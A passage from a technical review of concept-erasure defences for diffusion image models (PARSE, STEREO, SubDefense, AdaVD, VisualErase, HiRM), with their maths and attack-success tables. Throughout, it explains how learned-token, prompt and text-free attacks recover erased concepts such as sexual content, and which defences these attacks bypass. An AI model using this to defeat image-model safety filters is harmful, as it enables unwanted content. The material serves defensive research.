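Nguyen and colleagues tried to explain why erasing a handful of tokens can stop CCE. They ran textual inversion once on the original model and collected many tokens from the later steps. Erasing one of these with CA also disabled the others, whose cosine similarities with the erased token were between 0.6 and 1. A new search on the erased model then found tokens that worked, with similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4. This suggested that erasing a token, or a subspace of tokens, also disables anything with a similarity above about 0.6.

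They then collected tokens $x_1,x_2,\dots$ over several rounds and measured the similarity between later tokens and the span of the first $t$:

$$\cos(x,P_t x)=\frac{\lVert P_t x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

It exceeded 0.6 from $t=3$ onward. CCE's average success rate was 85.32% when STEREO's second stage erased two tokens and 3.21% when it erased three.

The drop is large, but three tokens do not span the concept in the usual mathematical sense. At a cosine of 0.6, 64% of a later token's squared length lies outside the subspace, so projecting out all three tokens would leave the vector with 80% of its length. In the simplified calculation for SubDefense, an attacker could make up for the loss with a vector 1.25 times as long. A similarity of 0.6 isn't enough for retraining either. The single combined token that Nguyen and colleagues calculated from three others also passed that threshold,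 and erasing it did not stop a new CCE search.

STEREO's own tests also show no jump at three. The next table gives its results for sexual content with different numbers of learned tokens and anchor prompts.

| Learned tokens | Anchor prompts | CCE success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 46.31 | 11.58 |
| 1 | 200 | 8.42 | 13.09 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.21 | 15.70 |
| 2 | 100 | 17.89 | 16.23 |
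| 2 | 5 | 32.63 | 16.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 41.05 | 17.28 |

Most of the gain came from the first learned token. The second prevented four more images out of 95, which could be chance. STEREO always erases the concept's name as well, so two learned tokens make three erased inputs, but the large drop still comes with the second input. With both tokens in place, cutting the anchor prompts from 200 to one brought CCE's success rate back to 41.05%. The number of tokens a defender needs therefore depends on the concept and the training, and is not three for diffusion models in general.

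SubDefense, by contrast, needed 350 directions to bring CCE below 20% on an ESD model. Both that test and STEREO's ablation used sexual content, so the choice of concept can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that SubDefense removes only the part of a vector that lies in the span and leaves the U-Net's response to the rest unchanged. Retraining changes how the U-Net responds, even to vectors that only resemble those in the training set, as the experiment with CA showed.

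A single token also provides more than one direction for training. The transformer mixes it with the other words, so each prompt that contains it yields up to 77 text-embedding vectors, and they change with the prompt. For a key or value matrix, the gradient is a sum over those vectors,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_n g_n c_n^\top,$$

where $c_n$ is a text-embedding vector and $g_n$ the error at the layer's output. Three tokens can therefore change the matrix in far more than three directions. For objects and sexual content, STEREO retrains the U-Net's other layers instead, where the effect on nearby inputs isn't linear at all.

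Some attacks still succeed after retraining, and SubDefense found 20 directions on a STEREO model that accounted for most of this remaining success. To measure how much of the protection comes from STEREO's learned tokens and how much from the retraining, one could project only those tokens out of an ESD model's vocabulary and then run CCE through that projection.

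## PARSE and other methods that protect benign directions

Retraining a model to erase a concept also changes its response to nearby concepts, which is why STEREO needs anchor prompts and SuMa needs a reference concept. A defender who uses a projection can protect nearby concepts more directly, by subtracting their directions from the subspace before projecting it out. PARSE (Saha et al., July 2026) does this in the value space. It builds on AdaVD, which has no such protection.

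### AdaVD and overlapping concepts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, remove a concept during generation, without training. (They are a different group from the one behind InGuard.) To erase Van Gogh, AdaVD encodes his name and keeps the vector for "gogh", which also carries information from the word before it. In each cross-attention layer, it calculates that token's value vector $t$ and removes the component along $t$ from the value vector $v$ of every token in the prompt except the start marker:

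$$v'=v-\frac{t^\top v}{\lVert t\rVert_2^2}\,t .$$

The trouble is that related concepts share directions. Wang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.65 between "Snoopy" and "Mickey", so erasing Snoopy this way would take $0.65^2=42\%$ of Mickey's squared length. AdaVD therefore multiplies the subtracted part by a factor that depends on the similarity:

$$\delta=\frac{2}{1+e^{-100\,(\cos(t,v)-0.93)}} .$$

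At a cosine of 0.65, $\delta is nearly zero and Mickey's vector is almost unchanged. At 0.93, $\delta$ is 1, which gives the ordinary projection. For the target itself, $\delta$ is almost 2, so AdaVD subtracts the vector almost twice and leaves it pointing the opposite way.

AdaVD preserves other styles very well. When Wang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the FID between images generated from Picasso prompts before and after the edit was 6.82 with AdaVD, 62.25 with SPM and 130.35 with SAFREE. AdaVD lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts from about 29 to 24.87, nearly the same score as with SPM.

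But the steep threshold also lets through anything that only resembles the target. At a cosine of 0.90, $\delta$ is 0.09, so a token very close to "gogh" keeps over nine tenths of its component along $t$. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure with ordinary words, in which AdaVD didn't remove Van Gogh's style from a prompt that also named *The Starry Night*. Doubling the factor or adding the painting's title to the targets fixed it.

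The AdaVD paper did not test an embedding-space attack, but Saha and colleagues did. CCE succeeded against AdaVD in 74.80% of cases for Van Gogh, compared with 65.50% on the original model, and in 95.46% of cases for "garbage truck", compared with 97.14%. AdaVD therefore gave no visible protection against a learned token.

### How PARSE chooses what to erase and what to keep

PARSE (Preservation aware Adaptive Ranked Subspace Expansion) first sorts the text encoder's vocabulary into an erase set and a retain set, according to how each token affects the generated image.

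Saha and colleagues write a short prompt for every token, such as "a photo of church", and measure $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$, the direction in which classifier-free guidance pushes the image. They record the strength of this push in every channel of the U-Net's layers and average it over random seeds and denoising steps, which gives each token a steering vector of 176,964 numbers. PARSE ranks the tokens by the cosine similarity between their steering vectors and the target's, and takes the top 1,000 as candidates.

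Some candidate tokens are too general to erase. "Fruit" steers the network much as "apple" does, but a defender who wants to erase apples should keep other fruit. PARSE therefore generates a few images for each token in advance and uses CLIP to check whether they show the target. Tokens whose images consistently show it go into the erase set, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain set.

PARSE then converts both sets into value vectors. Let the orthonormal columns of $R$ span the retain set, and let the columns of $E$ be the erase directions. The projector is

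$$E\leftarrow\operatorname{orth}\big((I-RR^\top)E\big),\qquad P=I-EE^\top,$$

where $\operatorname{orth}$ makes the columns orthonormal. The subtraction leaves $E$ perpendicular to everything in the retain span, so $Pr=r$ for every vector $r$ in that span.

Suppose the retain set consists of $r=(1,0)$ and the target is $e=(0.6,0.8)$. Removing $e$ directly would turn $r$ into $(0.64,-0.48)$, which has 36% less squared length. PARSE first subtracts the part of $e$ that lies along $r$, which leaves $(0,0.8)$, and rescales this to $(0,1)$. Removing $(0,1)$ leaves $r$ intact but turns the target into $(0.6,0)$, so the target keeps the 36% of its squared length that it shares with $r$.

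Whether this weakens the defence depends on what the network responds to. In the earlier linear model, the vector $g$ determined how strongly the concept appeared. If $g$ equals $e$, direct removal stops the attacker completely, while PARSE leaves them 60% of the strength. If $g$ is $(0,1)$, the part that belongs only to the target, PARSE stops the attacker completely, while direct removal leaves them 60%. Protecting benign concepts can therefore also improve security if the network responds to what distinguishes a church from other buildings.

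### Adding directions that an attack finds

A free vector can still lie outside both sets. After applying $P$, PARSE uses textual inversion on the edited model to find a token that brings the concept back. With $v$ for the new token's value vector, it calculates

$$\rho=(I-RR^\top)(I-EE^\top)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}.$$

This is the part of the token that neither set covers. If its length exceeds a threshold $\eta=0.6$, PARSE adds the direction and updates the projector:

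$$E\leftarrow\operatorname{orth}\!\left((I-RR^\top)\left[E,\ \frac{\rho}{\lVert\rho\rVert_2}\right]\right),\qquad P=I-EE^\top .$$

It then searches again, for up to five rounds, and stops early when $\rho$ is too short. As printed, the algorithm returns the model from before the last update, so a direction found in the fifth round would have no effect.

The threshold measures how much of a token lies outside both sets, not how well the token restores the concept. A length of 0.6 means that 36% of the squared length lies outside them. A token that restores the concept perfectly, but mostly through directions in the retain span, stays usable because the method protects those directions. An attacker who knew the retain set could search for such tokens.

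The same $P$ applies to every token, so a developer can multiply it into the value matrices, as SAFER does with its projection.

### Can the retain set leave anything to erase?

Saha and colleagues give the average size of the retain set as about 40,000 tokens. This is a problem for the algebra. Every value vector is $W_Vc$ for some text-embedding vector $c$ with 768 entries, so the value vectors of a layer span at most 768 dimensions, however many tokens there are. Forty thousand of them would almost certainly span all of these dimensions, including every direction in the erase set. In that case

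$$(I-RR^\top)E=0,\qquad P=I,$$

and the edit does nothing. The leftover $\rho$ would also be zero for every new token, so PARSE would never add one. On a computer, rounding errors would keep the result from being exactly zero, and $\operatorname{orth}$ would stretch those errors into full-length directions with no meaning.

The results show that the model changed a great deal, so the implementation presumably limits the rank of $R$. The paper states no limit, but its sensitivity test allows a rough estimate. If the two sets together span $k$ of the 768 dimensions, a random new direction has a leftover of squared length $1-k/768$ on average. For the leftover to pass the threshold of 0.6, $k$ has to be below about 490. Raising the threshold to 0.8 changed CCE's success rate for sexual content only from 3.41% to 3.44%, which suggests that the important tokens passed this threshold too. That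 would put $k$ below about 280. Learned tokens aren't random and probably overlap more with words, so $k$ could be lower still.

Limiting $R$ to the strongest few hundred directions of the retain set weakens the guarantee, because $Pr=r$ then holds exactly only for vectors in their span. The number of directions to keep is one of the most important choices in the method, since each extra direction helps protect ordinary images but reduces what the defence can remove.

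### Double projections

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explicitly address the same difficulty. Like UCE, their method edits the key and value matrices with a formula, but it requires the edit to leave the preserved concepts exactly as they were. UCE only minimises a total error, so it can damage a preserved concept close to the target.

Let $c$ be the text embedding of the target, $c^*$ its harmless replacement, and $Q$ the projection onto everything perpendicular to the preserved embeddings. The new matrix is

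$$W=W_0\left(I+\frac{(c^*-c)\,(Qc)^\top}{\lVert Qc\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

For a preserved embedding $p$, the product $(Qc)^\top p$ is zero, so the edit doesn't change its output. For the target $c$, $(Qc)^\top c=\lVert Qc\rVert_2^2$, so $Wc=W_0c^*$, and the target now produces the output that the replacement $c^*$ produced before the edit.

Zhang and colleagues obtain $c^*$ by projecting $c$ onto a "safe" subspace, which is the other projection in the title. If the safe subspace is the same as the preserved one, then $c^*-c=-Qc$ and the formula becomes

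$$W=W_0\left(I-\frac{(Qc)(Qc)^\top}{\lVert Qc\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

This is the PARSE projector for a single erase direction, applied to the text embedding instead of the values. The choice of $c^*$ also affects security. When $c^*$ lies inside the preserved subspace, the edit permanently deletes one direction. Otherwise, unless $c^*$ is perpendicular to $Qc$, the matrix in brackets is invertible, so some other embedding produces the old keys and values, as with UCE.

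Zhang and colleagues suggest preserving only concepts close to the target, to avoid protecting the whole space. When the list of preserved concepts is long, they keep only its $k$ strongest directions. The change to any preserved concept is then at most proportional to the singular value $\sigma_{k+1}$, the strength of the strongest direction they leave out. PARSE could limit its retain set in the same way.

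The edit takes 7.4 seconds. Across ten objects on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. Erasing "church" lowered accuracy on the others by 6.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this imperfect preservation to the text encoder, which adds information about position and context to each word, so the vector in a real prompt differs from the one they preserved.

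On FLUX, a newer image model, the method edits the embedding layers instead. After churches were erased, the classifier still recognised them in 12% of images, compared with 63% for UCE. The main experiments use ordinary prompts and include no embedding-space attack. A learned token would probably bypass the method, since it removes or redirects only one direction per concept.

### What PARSE achieves

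Saha and colleagues applied PARSE to the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and compared PARSE with other erasure methods. The table gives CCE's success rate in percent, and FID on 5,000 COCO captions.

| Model | CCE: sexual content | CCE: Van Gogh | CCE: garbage truck | FID: sexual content | FID: Van Gogh | FID: garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.85 | 65.50 | 97.14 | 14.23 | 14.23 | 14.23 |
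| AdaVD | 86.28 | 74.80 | 95.46 | 15.51 | 14.40 | 14.93 |
| STEREO | 5.43 | 16.89 | 9.76 | 16.71 | 16.25 | 16.42 |
| PARSE | 3.41 | 6.02 | 8.58 | 14.24 | 14.30 | 14.42 |

On these figures, PARSE resists CCE at least as well as STEREO and does almost no measurable harm to ordinary images. UnlearnDiff succeeded equally often against both methods, in 5.41% of cases for sexual content and in none for the other two concepts.

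An ablation shows where the protection comes from. All versions below use the full two-stage search for erase tokens.

| Version | CCE: sexual content | CCE: Van Gogh | CCE: garbage truck | FID: sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase set only | 22.00 | 20.00 | 26.00 | 15.15 |
| With retain set | 24.00 | 10.00 | 13.00 | 14.70 |
| With added directions | 4.20 | 7.50 | 10.50 | 15.20 |
| With both (PARSE) | 3.41 | 6.02 | 8.58 | 14.24 |

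Protecting the retain set halved CCE's success for Van Gogh and garbage trucks, which is consistent with the network responding to what is specific to the target. For sexual content, nearly all the gain came from the added directions. Adding them to the version with a retain set also improved the FID, from 14.70 to 14.24, which is odd because it removes more from the model. Almost all the attack rates for the partial versions are whole numbers, so they may come from a smaller test than the main results.

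Even without any learned token, PARSE held CCE to 24% for sexual content. SubDefense needed well over 300 directions to get that low. Part of the difference may arise because PARSE projects in every cross-attention layer, after the transformer, where an attacker can't simply compensate with a longer token. But Saha and colleagues don't report how many directions PARSE removes, so the two methods are hard to compare.

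FID over COCO captions also overstates preservation. In a broader object-erasure test, PARSE scored 66.8% on the stricter measure of how many other objects survive. This was better than AdaVD (62.4%) and UCE (23.4%), and the best result overall, but about a third of the images still failed. The paper's separate test on benign concepts draws them from PARSE's own retain set, so it measures only how well PARSE preserves the concepts it was built to protect.

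Saha and colleagues also propose a combined score, BEUS, the harmonic mean of

$$1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})}.$$

This score is a poor measure of security because it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its smaller term. At the original model's FID of 14.23, the second term is only 0.27. A defence that stops every attack would then score 0.42, and one that lets a fifth of them through would score 0.40.

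Once the token index exists, PARSE takes 10.7 minutes on one H100 GPU to erase a concept. Building the index takes about 4.9 hours on eight H100s, but a developer can reuse it for any concept on the same model.

The experiments don't apply PARSE to a model from which another method has already erased a concept. A developer could multiply the projector into that model's value matrices, but the index's ranking would have to come from the original model. On a model with churches erased, for example, the word "church" no longer steers the network towards churches. The search for new tokens could still run on the erased model.

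### Defending and testing with the same search

PARSE finds its extra directions with textual inversion, the same method the CCE attack uses. As with SubDefense, a low attack success rate may therefore partly show that the defender's search has stopped finding results. The ablation is somewhat reassuring, because the version without added directions doesn't use this search and still stops most attacks.

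In the supplement, Saha and colleagues replace the defender's search with CCE's own procedure or with UnlearnDiff, and the results barely change. But the table's column labels seem to be wrong. They refer to attacks with neighbouring concepts and paraphrases, yet for sexual content the textual inversion row contains 3.41% and 5.41%, which are the main table's figures for CCE and UnlearnDiff. Elsewhere the supplement gives 6.85% and 6.39% for neighbours and paraphrases.

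If the columns really show CCE and UnlearnDiff, then a defender who searches with UnlearnDiff limits CCE to a 3.36% success rate for sexual content. That would be good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on using the attacker's method, but it is hard to reconcile with the design. UnlearnDiff returns existing tokens, all of which are already in the erase set or the retain set. Apart from the effects of context, its leftover should be close to zero and fall below the threshold. PARSE would then add nothing, and CCE should succeed about 24% of the time, as it does without added directions.

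### Why the baseline figures disagree

Every claim that one defence beats another depends on the figures for the older methods, which vary widely between papers. The next table shows results for Van Gogh. The first five rows give CCE's success rates in percent.

| Model | Saha and colleagues | Srivatsan and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 27.20 | – | – | 75.22 |
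| UCE | 76.60 | – | – | 95.67 |
| RACE | 95.50 | 95.60 | 82 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.88 | 51.80 | 83 | – |
| STEREO | 16.89 | 17.00 | 0 | – |
| FID of STEREO | 16.25 | 16.19 | 28.04 | – |
| FID of the original model | 14.23 | 14.13 | 17.04 | – |

The largest gap is for ESD, and some of it comes from the scoring. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs that had produced the style on the original model, and accepted Van Gogh anywhere in the classifier's top three. Saha and colleagues used one fixed sentence and didn't select images this way. CCE succeeded in only 65.50% of cases even on their original model, so their scores have a lower ceiling.

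Scoring can't explain the whole gap, because it should also affect UCE, where the two papers' results differ by 19 points, compared with 48 on ESD. For sexual content, their ESD results are nearly the same (86.14% and 85.11%). The remaining explanation is something specific to ESD's Van Gogh model, such as different training settings or one unusually poor CCE search. Whatever the cause, 27.20% is too low to support the idea that ESD resists CCE for styles.

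The papers disagree about STEREO's image quality. Saha and colleagues report almost the same FID as Srivatsan and colleagues, which would normally confirm that Nguyen and colleagues tested a harsher version of STEREO.

But the figures in the PARSE paper may not be an independent check. They closely match those of Srivatsan and colleagues, even where one lucky or unlucky search should move a result by several points. For sexual content, the two papers' success rates for CCE agree to within 1.4 points on all seven erased models. Both papers use the same sentence for Van Gogh and the same kind of classifiers, which makes their results more similar but doesn't remove the variation between searches. The close match between the garbage truck and tench results, described earlier, also suggests that the figures may not be independent.

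The supplement raises a more serious doubt. For the original model and all eight older methods, its figures for Monet match those for Van Gogh to two decimal places, and its figures for "parachute" match those for "garbage truck" just as closely. Two painters can't plausibly give the same result nine times, so at least one set in each pair must be copied or mislabelled. PARSE's own results for the two painters are also nearly the same, at 6.01% for Monet and 6.02% for Van Gogh.

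The supplement compares PARSE with six more methods. One is ReCARE, a 2026 method that protects harmless concepts that often appear together with the target. CCE succeeded against it in 10.94% of cases for sexual content, 13.72% for Monet and 12.63% for "parachute". PARSE and the six methods rank in the same order under every attack, and in FID, for all three concepts, which is unusually regular for noisy measurements. The main text describes two of the six, TraSCE and SemanticSurgery, as mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although the supplement gives CCE success rates below 10% for both.

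PARSE's low attack success rates need to be replicated by another group, with a stated rank for the retain set and a new CCE search on each model. The case for subtracting benign directions is stronger than the case for these numbers, because the algebra is sound when the retain set is small enough, and Zhang and colleagues found separately that a similar constraint preserves other objects better than UCE does.

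## Where a constraint on text embeddings does not apply

PARSE, SAFER and double projections are built into the cross-attention matrices, so every copy of the model includes them. SAFREE and its successors run as separate steps in the software around the model.

### Who enforces the constraint

A company that hosts the model can enforce both kinds of constraint, but someone with a copy of the files can skip the separate steps. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) say this is why later research moved from steering generation to changing the weights.

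| Defence | Where the constraint sits | Does a copy of the files keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE, CE-SDWV, SAGE, SafeRedir | Software around the model | No |
| SubDefense | Token table, plus a projection of each new token | The table yes, the projection no |
| HiRM | Text encoder | Yes, until the user swaps the encoder |
| SAFER, PARSE, double projections | Key or value matrices | Yes |
| RECE, STEREO, SuMa | Weights of the image network | Yes |

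A merged constraint takes more work to undo, but it isn't permanent. Users can restore the original weights if they are public. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which light fine-tuning brought erased behaviour back.

Papers test these defenses with full access to the weights, and Chen and colleagues give three reasons: open models are popular, insiders may misuse a model, and weights leak. Their CCE test of SubDefense assumes an attacker who can optimise against the weights but whose token still passes through the defender's projection, such as someone who studies a leaked copy and then uploads a token to the company's service. If the attacker instead runs the copy without the projection, a better guide is CCE's success rate on the erased model without SubDefense (85.11% for sexual content on ESD).

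A service that accepts only text is safer than these tests suggest, because CCE cannot be used against it and an attacker without the weights has to find a prompt on another model and hope that it transfers. When Chen and colleagues took UnlearnDiff's prompts from ESD and used them on FMN, UCE and SPM, the success rate was higher than that of ordinary prompts in six of nine cases, by at most 18 percentage points. It was lower in the other three, including churches on FMN, where it fell from 51.56% to 6.19%. CCE's tokens for churches transferred much better, with success rates of 70% to 93% on the other three models. None of those models had SubDefense. Full-access results are therefore close to a worst case for a text-only service, but a service that accepts uploaded tokens should expect similar results.

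### Recovery without the text input

A text-side defence replaces the text embedding $c$ with some $D(c)$ and leaves the image network's weights $\theta$ alone. If the prompt is empty, the network predicts

$$\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,D(c_\varnothing)\big),$$

where $c_\varnothing$ is the same for every picture. A defence that spares harmless prompts should leave $c_\varnothing$ nearly unchanged, and the prediction then hardly differs from the one before the defence. Whatever the network can draw from the noisy latent alone, it can still draw.

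Studies from 2026 recovered erased content through routes like this. Shi and colleagues found that a model can stop producing a concept while its image network still responds to it, although they caution that the signals they fed into the network came from the original model. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from TINA+, a test that uses no text, on a range of erased models. The table shows the success rates for Van Gogh in percent.

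| Model | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiff | CCE | No text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

The original model reaches only 76% without text, so AdvUnlearn's 68% is almost no improvement on this route. STEREO does better for Van Gogh. For one celebrity's face, however, it stopped all six text-based attacks completely but failed the text-free test in 94% of cases. Retraining the image network is therefore not enough if the training always uses a prompt.

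Like textual inversion, the test uses pictures of the concept, so its success doesn't show that the network still stores that concept.

### VisualErase: retraining with and without a prompt

VisualErase, from October 2026, trains the network on pairs of pictures. For Van Gogh, Xiang and colleagues took 100 images in his style and made ten realistic versions of each, keeping the scene and layout. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the stylised image and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of its realistic counterpart. The method adds noise to the first, $z_t=\alpha_t z^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict

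$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

In ordinary training the target would be $\epsilon$, which leads back to the stylised image, whereas subtracting the new target leads to the realistic one. The two targets nearly agree early in generation, when the latent is almost pure noise and $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ is small, and the correction grows as the image forms.

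Two terms of the loss train the network on this target, one with the image's prompt and one with an empty prompt. A third keeps the network's predictions for the realistic pictures close to the original model's. An ablation on Van Gogh measures each part's contribution.

| Training | Success without text (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With prompt only | 66 | 16.0 |
| With empty prompt only | 2 | 25.3 |
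| Both | 0 | 22.0 |
| Both, plus the third term | 0 | 14.7 |

Training with the prompt alone barely helps, even though it uses the same picture pairs and changes the same weights.

The choice of weights also matters. When Xiang and colleagues kept the full loss but trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the text-free test still succeeded in 46% of cases. Training the query and output matrices as well reduced this to 2%. A likely reason is that an empty prompt gives every picture the same keys and values, so editing their matrices only replaces one fixed set with another, while the queries and outputs depend on what the picture contains. PARSE, SAFER and double projections on Stable Diffusion edit only keys or values and don't train on empty prompts, so the test would probably succeed against them in more than 46% of cases.

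I would treat VisualErase's row of zeros with some caution. Each figure for Van Gogh rests on about 50 cases, and zero successes in 50 would not be surprising even with a true rate of 5%. The CCE search also seems to have been weak. It succeeded in 8% of Van Gogh cases on ESD, where Chen and colleagues measured 75.22%. For sexual content, it succeeded in 3.5% of cases on the original model and 46.5% on ESD, although an unerased model ought to be the easier target. I would put more weight on the text-free result, but that test uses an empty prompt, as did half the training. Xiang and colleagues did not design an attack against VisualErase itself.

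The main results measure quality only on COCO captions, so they would not show whether the network now also turns a Monet into a realistic scene.

### HiRM and tests that keep the prompt

HiRM (February 2026) is the method by Lee and colleagues that trains only the first block of the CLIP encoder and measures the error at the last. In the version they tested here, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i-s_i\rVert_2^2,$$

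where $h_i$ is the encoder's final output at position $i$ for a prompt such as "Van Gogh", and $s_i$ is the output for a replacement such as "painting".

If a text-side edit leaves the image network's abilities intact, HiRM should do badly on tests that target that network. Lee and colleagues used two such tests, both from Lu and colleagues. In the first, the original model carries out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The second adds extra noise during generation and keeps the best of several attempts. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles.

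| Model | Finishing a started picture | Added noise | Other concepts, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD (cross-attention only) | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| HiRM | 9.4 | 7.0 | 81.1 |

HiRM does much better than UCE on these tests, so a text-side edit does not necessarily fail them. In both tests, however, the erased model still receives a prompt that names the concept, and the edited encoder processes it.

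Classifier-free guidance, which pushes the picture along $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$, may explain the gap. Lu and colleagues set up UCE to treat the erased concept like an empty prompt, which makes $\epsilon_c$ almost equal to $\epsilon_\varnothing$. Guidance then has almost no effect, and the network finishes whatever the latent already contains, such as half a church. HiRM maps the concept to something else (an elephant in one set of object experiments), so guidance keeps pushing the picture away from the church.

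HiRM keeps the original image network, so its erasure has no effect without a prompt. In the text-free test, that network produced Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases. A similar rate is a reasonable guess for HiRM, though Lee and colleagues report no such test.

Lee and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from Lu and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods. HiRM's 81.1% on other concepts is higher than the roughly 78% that Lu and colleagues measured for the original model on the same set, so differences of a few points probably reflect the set-up. Lee and colleagues also report only the five-step version of the first test. With a ten-step start, UCE's rate rises to 62.1% and STEREO's to 21.2%. Among attacks through the text, UnlearnDiff succeeded against HiRM in 19.01% of cases for sexual content, and Lee and colleagues did not test HiRM with CCE.

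### Models with other text encoders

Chen and colleagues evaluated SubDefense mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with its CLIP encoder, which they list as a limitation. VisualErase's results also come from v1.4. Newer models often have more than one text encoder. SDXL uses two versions of CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, an encoder that Google trained on text alone.

Suppose two encoders supply embeddings $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the concept appears with strength $g_1^\top c_1+g_2^\top c_2$. Projecting $c_1$ can remove at most the first term. The second still contains the other encoder's representation of "church", which an attacker can target. A defender therefore has to constrain both embeddings, and directions from one encoder don't work in the other because each has its own vocabulary table and embedding space.

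In HiRM, Lee and colleagues put their edited CLIP encoder into FLUX and left the other text encoder, T5, unchanged. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content, the success rate fell from 87–88% to 38–44%. This is a useful reduction for a change that needs no training on FLUX, but many of the prompts still succeed. The edited encoder worked better in a FLUX model already erased with ESD, where it lowered the rate on one of the sets from 41.05% to 12.63%.

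Moving SubDefense to T5 would require repeating its search in a larger space. T5's vectors in FLUX have 4,096 entries, so removing 100 directions would reduce a random vector's squared length by only 2.4%, compared with 13% in CLIP. Each removed direction would probably harm ordinary prompts less, but the attacker would still have 3,996 dimensions, and nobody knows how many of them can evoke a concept.

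Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also lack the separate cross-attention layers that some defences edit. Text and image vectors exchange information in a shared attention step, so a projection inside a later layer no longer acts on the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying double projections to FLUX's embedding layers. Averaged over ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.0% of images, down from 90.6%, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 0.6 points. With UCE, the figures were 23.9% and 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues left out ESD because they considered it incompatible with FLUX, which predicts a quantity other than noise, but Lee and colleagues ran an adapted version of it.

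A filter on the encoded prompt is easier to transfer to other models. SAFREE roughly halved the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Yoon and colleagues also applied it to video models, and on CogVideoX-5B it cut the share of unsafe results for sexual content from 76% to 30%.

All of these tests on newer models used written prompts. The CCE results for the defences come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so it is unknown how well any of them resists a free embedding on a model with two or three text encoders.
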